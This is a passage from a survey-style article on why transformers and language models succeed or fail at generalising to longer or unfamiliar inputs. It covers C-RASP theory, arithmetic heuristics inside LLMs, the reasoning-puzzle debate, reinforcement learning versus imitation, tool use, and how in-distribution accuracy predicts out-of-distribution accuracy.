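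No C-RASP program computes parity. In strings made only of ones, the count of ones rises steadily with length, so any comparison between counts and constants eventually becomes always true or always false. The number of positions where the comparison holds then either rises steadily or stops rising, so comparisons that use this new count eventually stop changing too. The same reasoning applies to any number of further levels. Every C-RASP program therefore gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings of ones, but the correct answer changes with each added one.

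*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* conjectured that transformers generalise to new lengths on tasks that have a short program in the language RASP-L. Huang and colleagues later proved a formal version for C-RASP, a related language, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025).

Their theorem concerns an idealised learner, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) outlines. For each training length n, the learner chooses among transformers of limited precision in which the effect of one position on another depends only on the distance between them and vanishes beyond some distance. It picks one that fits every input up to length n perfectly, preferring simple ones. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is also right on longer inputs once n is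 large enough. The theorem covers transformers without positional encodings and, for an extended version of C-RASP, those with absolute ones. It does not give how large n must be or establish that gradient descent behaves like this learner.

### Which automata can a transformer follow?

A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found a procedure that decides whether any regular language has a C-RASP program. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, the set of different effects that a string can have on the automaton. This set can be much larger than the set of states.

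Strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa form one language, and strings built from ab and aabb form another. The automata for the two languages look very similar, but transformers trained on one language performed very differently on longer strings from transformers trained on the other.

The two languages differ in what a program can check by counting. Let the height at any point be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In the first language, every trip below zero reaches −2 exactly once. The number of trips must therefore equal the number of visits to −2 whenever the height returns to zero, and a program can check this along with limits on the height. In the second language, a trip above zero may reach 2 once or not at all. The string abaababb is illegal because its second trip reaches 2 twice, but it has the same totals as the legal string aabbaabb, two trips and two visits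 to 2, so comparing these totals doesn't reveal the error. The researchers' algebraic criterion shows that no other C-RASP program can recognise this language either.

A one-bit memory, known as a flip-flop, also cannot be expressed in C-RASP. The input is a series of instructions to store a 0, store a 1 or do nothing, and the answer is the last bit stored. Counting the instructions does not show which bit that was.

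To test the theory, Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages. The networks had to name the automaton's state after every symbol. The researchers trained them on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training lengths. On the other languages, it usually fell sharply soon after 50 symbols.

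The researchers tested every language under favourable conditions. They removed positional encodings, chose the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 random starts and plotted the best successful run. The failures outside C-RASP are more convincing because so much searching found no exception. The successes show what training can achieve, but a typical run may do worse.

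### How long must the training inputs be?

Two programs may agree on all short strings and first disagree on a very long one. Let L(c) be the string length needed to tell apart any two C-RASP programs of size at most c that compute different functions. A learner that knows c and sees the right answer for every string up to length L(c) can identify the function by elimination.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate an upper bound on L(c), even for programs with only two levels of counting. With such a bound, an algorithm could find out whether a program ever answers yes by trying every string up to that length. But a C-RASP program can encode equations in whole numbers. The numbers of x's, y's and z's in a string represent the unknowns, and the program can check, for example, that the number of z's is the product of the other two. The program answers yes on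 some string exactly when the equations have a solution. No algorithm can decide whether a solution exists for all such equations, which was the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. L(c) therefore grows faster than any computable function.

This result covers the worst program of each size, and particular tasks can be much easier. For programs with one level of counting, such as majority, Chen and colleagues had already found a bound in 2025 that grows with the square of the largest constant in the program.

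Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also bounded the training length needed for a fragment in which programs may add counts and compare them with constants but may not subtract one count from another. Such a program can check whether a string has more than ten a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's. The fragment is as expressive as transformers that use fixed precision throughout. Training strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are enough, and in the worst case at least one string of that length is necessary.

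Covering all strings of exponential length would take a doubly exponential number of examples. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to an exponential number by considering the length of a string's description instead of the length of the string itself. For example, "a × 1,000, then b" is a short description of a string of 1,001 characters. For the restricted fragment, and for programs with one level of counting, any two programs that compute different functions give different outputs on some string whose description has polynomial length. There are only exponentially many such descriptions, so a training set with one string for each is enough to tell these programs apart.

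This may explain why transformers fail to generalise to new lengths on parity limited to strings with at most 2k ones, even at moderate values of k. The task has a C-RASP program, which checks whether the count is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 2k, so transformers should generalise. But the program has to list k + 1 cases, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k a's needs only the number k, which takes few digits, and Zetzsche and colleagues give a bound for it that is polynomial in k. They trained small transformers on this second task for values of k up to 64. At two to three times the training length, accuracy was at least 93.8% for every k.

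The explanation is plausible but unproven. The bound is only an upper limit, so bounded parity might need far fewer examples. The same failure could also occur because gradient descent has difficulty learning parity.

### Seven theories compared

C-RASP is one of several theories of what transformers can do. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven, using tasks that included majority, parity, addition, bracket matching, lookups and paths through graphs. To test the effect of length, they trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three network sizes with each of the nine positional encodings, and five random starts for each combination. They counted a task as easy if at least one trained network scored 90% or more at every size, on a scale where the best constant answer usually scores 0%.

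The table shows how many of each theory's predictions held in this test. Each theory covers 16 of the tasks, except sensitivity, which covers six.

| Theory | What limits transformers, according to the theory | "Hard" predictions that held | "Easy" predictions that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | They can only count over prefixes | 8 of 9 | 5 of 7 |
| Star-free | Each attention head reads one earlier position | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
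| AC⁰ | They resemble shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| TC⁰ | As AC⁰, but with gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold | 2 of 2 | 6 of 14 |
| MPC | Positions exchange messages in a few rounds | 2 of 2 | 6 of 14 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later tokens | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Sensitivity | Training fails if too many single-bit changes flip the answer | 1 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
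| **Total** | | **27 of 34** | **33 of 68** |

Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy. An "easy" prediction usually means that suitable weights exist, or only that the theory doesn't rule them out, and training may still not find them. Most of the tasks were also hard, so calling every task hard would have been right for 10 of the 16. Among the theories that cover all 16, only C-RASP did better, with 13.

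Two of C-RASP's three wrong predictions were for tasks with one or two types of bracket, nested at most four deep. C-RASP predicts that transformers can learn these tasks for all lengths, but the transformers solved them only at the lengths used in training.

The third error was in the opposite direction, because transformers learned a task for which C-RASP has no program. In this task, one-hop induction, the network finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and returns the symbol that follows it. For c a d b a, the answer is d. C-RASP cannot do this because its counts give every position the same weight and cannot pick one out by its content. Of the 27 combinations of network size and encoding, 5 generalised up to size 256. The networks failed on chains of two or three such lookups, as expected from C-RASP. In the tests at a fixed size, they solved chains of two only for sequences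 of eight symbols and never solved chains of three.

Altabaa and colleagues also proved that making up for the missing lookup can require a large program. For a retrieval task with keys of m bits, a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2ᵐ/m, which is about 52,000 for 20-bit keys. A single ordinary attention head needs a width proportional to m.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

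C-RASP correctly predicts that transformers will fail on long parity strings, but they can fail on short ones too. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, so each appeared about 256 times. Even so, the five networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of a sample of their training examples right. A table of 256 answers would have been enough, so a limit on what transformers can represent at unlimited length does not explain this failure. The result also makes it less likely that, as Abbe and colleagues had expected, ordinary transformers can easily learn the parity of all the bits by counting.

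The researchers suspect that Hahn and Rofin's 2024 sensitivity theory comes closest to the actual cause. Flipping any bit of an n-bit string changes its parity, but on average only about √n of the n possible flips change its majority. According to the theory, when a transformer computes a function as sensitive as parity, small changes to its weights would spoil the computation, so the weights that work are isolated points that training is unlikely to reach.

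C-RASP also correctly predicted that transformers would fail to learn to tell whether a particular edge was on a list of edges, but this failure depended on how the researchers trained the networks. When they put the question before the list and labelled every edge as a match or not, the networks learned the task at most sizes, and one combination generalised to size 256.

These findings are compatible with C-RASP's success on the 125 regular languages. That test covered only tasks that an automaton can solve, and it used one kind of network and a long search for good runs. Altabaa and colleagues used more varied tasks and five random starts per combination. For brackets, the network also had to name all the legal next symbols after every bracket in the string. Networks may therefore need more searching or longer training to learn some of C-RASP's "easy" tasks.

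The success on one-hop induction does not contradict the theorem either, because it came from relative positional encodings, which the idealised learner does not cover. The test may also have been easier than it looked. With four symbols and no immediate repeats, the previous occurrence of the current symbol is within the last eight positions about 94% of the time, regardless of sequence length. A network that searched only a short window could therefore pass at every length.

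### Merging states in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries an internal state forward, much like an automaton. It applies the same update at every step, so a longer input only means more steps. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied such networks on streaming parity, where the network outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After enough training on short sequences, the networks abruptly began to give correct answers on sequences of any length.

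This happens because internal states merge. At first, each sequence of bits puts the network in a different state, so the 14 sequences of one to three bits produce 14 states. But the sequences 1 and 01 require the same answer, and still do when the same bits are added to both. If training merges their states, the network must treat them alike from then on, because its later outputs depend only on its current state and the new bits. Once only two states remain, and a 1 switches between them while a 0 leaves the state unchanged, the network is a parity automaton. It then works for sequences of any length, provided that small errors in the state die out instead of accumulating.

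An ordinary transformer has no single state to merge, since each layer attends to all the tokens so far. The streaming task is also easier for the recurrent network to start learning than the transformers' task was, because the parity of one or two bits is simple to learn and the same update then applies to longer sequences.

### Written-out steps at new lengths

A scratchpad gives a transformer something like a recurrent state, because the transformer reads back what it has written. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation. Kraus and colleagues examined how much of this power remains if the transformer must also learn to generalise to longer scratchpads.

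With standard positional encodings and a fixed set of tokens, most of the power that scratchpads add does not extend to longer inputs. If the steps for a yes-or-no task have a program in C-RASP with positions, the task provably belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits with threshold gates can solve. Transformers without scratchpads are already limited to this class. Tracking a long series of rearrangements of five objects and evaluating nested logical formulas are both widely believed to lie outside it.

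The way the steps are written matters even within this class. A scratchpad that goes through a string bit by bit must find the next unread bit at every step, and this lookup tends to fail at new lengths. For parity, Kraus and colleagues had the model alternate between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it had written one more word than there were ones in the input. The last word is the answer, so for 1101 the model writes "even", "odd", "even", "odd". Each step requires only the previous word and a comparison of counts, which C-RASP can express. Transformers trained this way on lengths up to 30 still did well at 60, whereas those trained with a standard scratchpad failed.

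Harder tasks need two further changes. The first is to give each item in the input its own marker, called a signpost, so that the model can refer to the item by name instead of by position. The second is to record each old value along with the new one. Suppose a memory cell starts at 0 and then changes to 1, 0 and 1. If the scratchpad records only the new values, the model has to find the last entry to get the current value, which is the flip-flop problem again. If the scratchpad records "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", the model only has to count. There are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the cell holds 1.

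Kraus and colleagues proved that with both changes and an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can generalise to new lengths on any task that a computer can carry out. The scratchpad grows only in proportion to the computer's running time and the length of the input. Real models have a limited context, so they need only a finite set of signposts, but they still need some training on each one. The researchers provided this training by starting the numbering at random points.

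In experiments on rearrangements of five objects, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved performance further. These results come from the best three training runs for each format, chosen with a validation set that included longer inputs. The test inputs were only up to about twice the training length. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three pretrained language models on longer inputs.

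The main obstacle now is that nobody has shown how gradient descent can reliably find the solutions that the idealised learner finds. The format is another obstacle, because a record of value changes is easy to define for a simulated computer with numbered memory cells, but for many real problems it is unclear what the cells would be.

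## What language models learn in place of a full algorithm

Most of the networks discussed so far were small and learned a single task. Large language models train on vast amounts of text. Sums and puzzles are only a tiny part of it, yet the models answer many such questions correctly. Research on arithmetic suggests that some models combine many heuristics, each of which helps on some range of inputs, rather than looking up stored answers or following the procedure taught in schools.

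### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models with no extra training in arithmetic complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It focuses on Llama3-8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

The researchers first used activation patching to find the parts of the model that do the calculation. They ran the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its internal activity. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activity of one part with that part's recorded activity. If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that part mattered to the calculation.

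A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

Patching single neurons showed that about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to calculate the answers. To see what each neuron responded to, the researchers plotted its activity for different pairs of numbers. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one recognisable pattern.

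These neurons determine the answer together, by adding up their contributions. In the simplified example below, each of four heuristics gives one point to every number that fits it. The first heuristic comes from the neuron just described, and the other three are invented.

| Candidate for 226 − 68 | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 165 | Even | Remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
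| 158 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without the "even" heuristic, 158 would tie with 153 and 163. Real models have many more heuristics that overlap, so losing one does less damage. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on prompts that matched the heuristic fell by an average of 29% from an initial 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that matched the same prompt did much more harm. In the model Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

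The prompts the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, so a lack of matching heuristics does not seem to explain its errors. On the prompts it got wrong, however, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Across the checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. But the earliest checkpoint examined came after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, so an earlier method could have been missed.

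A heuristic covers many sums, so a model can answer a sum that never appeared in its training data. But a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results in the thousands. Nikankin and colleagues warn that they chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

### Partial rules that fit together

A few suitable heuristics can together approximate an algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two complementary paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit.

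For 47 + 38, suppose the first path places the sum somewhere from 80 to 89 and the second finds that it ends in 5. Only 85 fits both. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the two paths together give the exact sum whenever the first finds the right range of ten, without passing a carry from one digit to the next. Estimating this closely is harder for longer numbers, because a range of ten covers about a twentieth of the possible sums of two two-digit numbers but only about one in 200,000 of the possible sums of two six-digit numbers.

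Other researchers had found in 2024 that language models use wave-like features for addition, much like the angles in the modular addition network. Nikankin and colleagues consider these features part of the bag of heuristics. The findings are easier to reconcile than the words "heuristic" and "circuit" suggest, since a structured circuit can consist of partial rules. Such a circuit is a general algorithm only if its rules cover every valid input.

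### The order in which transformers learn to add

People add from the units digit upwards because each carry affects the next digit. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found that transformers learn in nearly the opposite order. The researchers trained networks with about 10 million weights to add four numbers from 0 to 999, with one token per digit. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, tens and units. Having the networks write the answer from the units digit upwards did not change this order and slowed learning overall.

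This is probably because the network first learns whatever correlates most directly with the answer. Large leading digits make a large total more likely, so the network can start learning the thousands digit early. A single input digit doesn't help predict the last digit of the total. For example, if two digits are added and one is 7 while the other is random, the total is equally likely to end in any digit from 0 to 9. But if there is no carry, the other digit must be 0, 1 or 2, so the total ends in 7, 8 or 9. The network needs to predict carries to get the higher digits right, and once it can partly do so, the lower digits become easier to learn.

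To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random number from 0 to 3. The error rates for most of the lower digits then stayed close to 90%, the rate for guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The same happened when the answers were correct but the training loss left out the thousands digit, so it is unlikely that the model failed because the random labels disrupted training.

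The order was the same in networks with 100 million weights and in a pretrained language model with a billion weights, fine-tuned on the task. Two scratchpad formats changed the order, but neither matched the order humans use. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, networks learned the digits at both ends of the answer first and worked towards the middle, much like the transformers that never learned the middle digits of four-digit products.

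Learning several skills at once also affected how networks handled data unlike their training data. A network trained to sort numbers learned at about the same time to compare the digits in each position, although only the first digit that differs should decide the order. Its error rate was 1.7% on ordinary test lists. Other test lists contained pairs such as 6589 and 6682, where the hundreds digits suggest one order and the units digits suggest the other. The network mixed up the digits of different numbers in 6.63% of these cases, for example by writing 6582 and 6689, compared with 3.61% when both digits suggested the same order.

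Ten open language models also lost accuracy when word problems contained more numbers to add, often because they left out or repeated a number. These mistakes resemble the sorting errors but may have a different cause.

### Familiar steps and compounding errors

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues studied how the language models of the time handled tasks with many steps that depend on each other, such as multiplying long numbers. They concluded that the models matched parts of a problem to calculations from their training data, without learning a systematic way to combine the steps. Such a model can solve a new problem made of familiar parts but fails when the parts are unfamiliar.

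The paper also argued that errors compound from step to step. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a 1,000-step calculation is entirely right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-step calculation only 0.005% of the time.

These results come from models that had little training in writing out long calculations. Later "reasoning models" learned to write scratchpads of thousands of tokens before answering, and researchers began to debate whether these models had learned general procedures.

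### The dispute about puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

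The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with and without extended reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty where accuracy reached zero, the reasoning models started to write less, although most were far from their output limits.

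Two further results seemed to be evidence that the models had not learned a general procedure. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt did not noticeably help on the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but failed within the first 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a puzzle may matter more than the length of its solution, since the models could solve a five-disk tower in 31 moves but not a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Large River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web.

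Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the experiment had confused reasoning with typing. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
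| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the solution for 13 disks. Lawsen also pointed out that some models stop early and write that they are doing so to avoid a long answer. A second objection was that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution if the boat holds only three people, yet the models received a score of zero for not solving them.

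In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argue that their main finding survives. Performance on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks, far below the output limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 required moves, too early to be caused by running out of space. On River Crossing, most models failed even with three pairs, which is solvable.

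The objection about unsolvable puzzles was therefore correct but affected only part of the data. The output limit explains the failures on the largest towers but not those on medium ones. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves with seven disks, then placed disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

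### What new tests found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. The model still failed more and more often from about eight disks upward. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved back and forth without making progress.

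River Crossing gave a very different result once every puzzle had a solution. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easier because a simple pattern solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair returns with the boat, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Actors always travel with their own agents, so the pattern never breaks the rule. The smaller puzzles require a search through positions where most moves break the rule. So neither the number of moves nor the number of people is a good measure of difficulty.

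Newer models can solve harder puzzles before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro reliably solved most puzzles up to level 5 or 6, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did nearly as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the original study, typically failed between levels 1 and 3 on the puzzles with many constraints or steps. The level at which models collapsed had risen considerably in about a year, but all six still collapsed as the puzzles got harder.

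### A gradual error can look like a collapse

A model's accuracy can drop suddenly without the model switching to a worse method. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that attention is always slightly inaccurate, that its errors add up over a long task, and that an answer goes wrong only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

They describe the error as a vector with q components, one for each direction in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Each component follows a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the task's length, c. If q is 2, their formula for the accuracy simplifies to

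a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. The table uses an invented noise rate of r = 0.0001 and compares the result with independent errors at each step, set to give the same accuracy at a length of 100.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

In the right-hand column, accuracy stays near 100% and then falls steeply, even though the noise rate never changes. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on three reasoning models and eight tasks, including reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, and much better than a formula that assumes independent errors, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one.

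The formula shows that a steep fall in accuracy is weak evidence for a "collapse of reasoning". Its good fit does not prove that attention errors cause the fall, since the researchers inferred this mechanism from accuracy without observing it inside the models. The formula also does not explain why reasoning models write less on harder puzzles.

If the problem is accumulated error, dividing the task into short, separate steps should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system generated one move at a time, chose each move by voting among several answers, and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

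A simplified calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is then practically zero without voting, about 4% with a majority vote among three answers at each step, and about 99% with a vote among five. Voting would not help if the model made the same mistake every time, so the result suggests that the model could reliably apply the rule to one position. However, the researchers had to divide the task into steps for it.

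### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training makes it more likely to write what it wrote in successful attempts. Imitation learning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce worked solutions. One might expect reinforcement learning to generalise better, because it rewards any method that works instead of one particular solution text.

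Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tasks was a card game where the player combines the values of four cards to reach a target number. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved results under the changed rules, while further imitation training made them worse. The models had some imitation training before the reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning works well alone.

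*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) reports a case where a model learned a good method through reinforcement learning but stopped using it on harder problems. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, together with an output. The model had to find several inputs that produce this output. They trained it on 18 functions and tested it on others.

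Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder when divided by 5, so that both 3 and 8 become 3. One way to find an input for the output 3142 is to work backwards, which Pang and Wang call derivation. The first digit must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and so on. The other strategy, enumeration, is to guess complete strings and check them. There are 10,000 strings of four digits but 10 billion of ten digits, so guessing quickly becomes impractical as the strings get longer.

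After training, the model solved about 90% of problems with new functions when the outputs had the familiar length of four to six digits and the task asked for two solutions. It used derivation in 85% of cases. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the task asked for three to six solutions. On three harder tests, which used longer outputs or functions that changed the length of the string, the model used derivation less than 50% of the time. Accuracy fell to 6% on the functions that changed the length. Most failures were loops in which the model kept guessing until it ran out of tokens.

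Derivation was a valid method that would have worked on the harder problems too, so this differs from a shortcut that happened to earn the reward. The model seems to have chosen its strategy too early. A simple classifier could predict the strategy from the model's internal activity better than chance before the model had written anything about the function.

Pang and Wang then mixed in an equal number of problems where each output has only one possible input. These problems were less similar to the test problems and not clearly harder. The new model used derivation almost twice as often on the harder tests and was much more accurate on them, while its accuracy on familiar problems barely changed. The classifier could predict the new model's strategy only after the model had analysed the function.

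Pang and Wang explain the improvement by noting that working out one digit rules out many candidate strings at once, whereas a wrong guess rules out only one. Lucky guesses are rarer when there is a single solution, so derivation has a larger advantage and earns more of the reward. Two other changes that made guessing less useful, a shorter limit on the answer and extra conditions on the digits, also increased the use of derivation.

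A model trained on three single-solution problems for every ordinary one used derivation, the right strategy, most often. But it was less accurate than one trained on equal numbers of each, because it made more mistakes in carrying out the steps. The experiments did not include imitation learning, so they do not contradict Chu and colleagues. They show that a model which solves familiar problems by a sound method will not necessarily use that method on harder ones.

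### How quickly the verdicts age

Claims about what language models cannot do have not lasted long. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve all of the games, while the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the collection was released in March. Some models mistook a new game for a familiar one. These results looked like good evidence that the models relied on resemblance to their training data.

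Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on another harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The model was the same, so the 37-percentage-point difference came from the harness.

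A high score disproves the claim that such a system can't solve these games, but it doesn't show how the system solves them. The model may infer new rules in a general way, or it may have learned more heuristics that happen to cover the games. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model may have the necessary skill but lose track of what it has already tried. The gap in scores between the two harnesses suggests that this kind of problem can lower a score substantially.

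### Running code instead of simulating it

A model that writes a program does not have to carry out every step itself. Lawsen asked several models for a function that prints the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They usually succeeded with fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would take about 330,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that this tests something else. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so a model may reproduce one from memory, and running it does not show whether the model can follow the steps. The objection is fair if the question is what the network itself can do, but it matters less to someone who only needs the right answer.

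Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoid memorised solutions by generating a new random rule for each puzzle. The rule's output is the XOR of a list of terms, each of which is 1 if its switch is on and a particular set of bits are all 1. The model receives the terms found so far and some new examples, and must find the next term. This requires calculating what the known terms contribute to each example, cancelling that contribution, and finding the bits that explain what remains.

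Adding known terms does not make the last part of the task any harder, but a mistake in any one term reverses the result of the XOR. Suppose a model evaluates each active term correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, and half the terms are active. With 20 known terms, it cancels their contribution correctly in 91% of examples. With 200, this falls to 57%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

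Koplow and colleagues found that the accuracy of language models working alone collapsed as the number of known terms grew, and that smaller models failed earlier than frontier models. Both avoided this collapse when they could write and run code. The prompt contained all the necessary information in either case, so the failures were not due to missing facts. Code helped partly because it carried out each step exactly, which kept small errors from building up.

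Programs can still be wrong, but a mistake in a program's rule usually recurs whenever that rule applies, so testing the program on a small case can expose it. A model that works through 1,000 steps itself may make an error at any of them, and at a different one on the next attempt. Longer inputs to a program take more computing time but add no new random errors. Running code does not correct a misunderstanding of the task, so a model that mistakes a new game for a familiar one will write a program that follows the wrong rules.

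## What test scores reveal about failure on new data

Someone choosing between trained models often knows only their accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. That accuracy does not guarantee similar accuracy on a different distribution, but it might still show which model will do best there. In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested many models on both kinds of data and reported that those with higher scores on the training distribution nearly always had higher scores on the other.

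### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues plotted each model as a point, with its in-distribution accuracy on one axis and its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on the other. The points lay close to a straight line after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the position on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

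Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, write the relation as

|Φ⁻¹(acc(f, P)) − a·Φ⁻¹(acc(f, Q))| ≤ ε

for every model f, where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform and ε is small. The line rises if a is positive and falls if it is negative. With a = 2 and ε = 0, models that score 90%, 95% and 99% on familiar data score 74%, 79% and 88% on new data. Every model loses accuracy, but their order stays the same.

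Mania and Sra proposed two conditions that would explain such a line, both of which suggest a mild shift. The first is that each example is about as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. The second is that a more accurate model rarely misclassifies an example that a less accurate model gets right.

Miller and colleagues suggested that developers could simplify their work by focusing on one measure. Other researchers took the line as evidence that shortcuts which raise in-distribution accuracy but lower out-of-distribution accuracy are rare in practice. Such shortcuts are still possible in theory.

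### Datasets where the relation reverses

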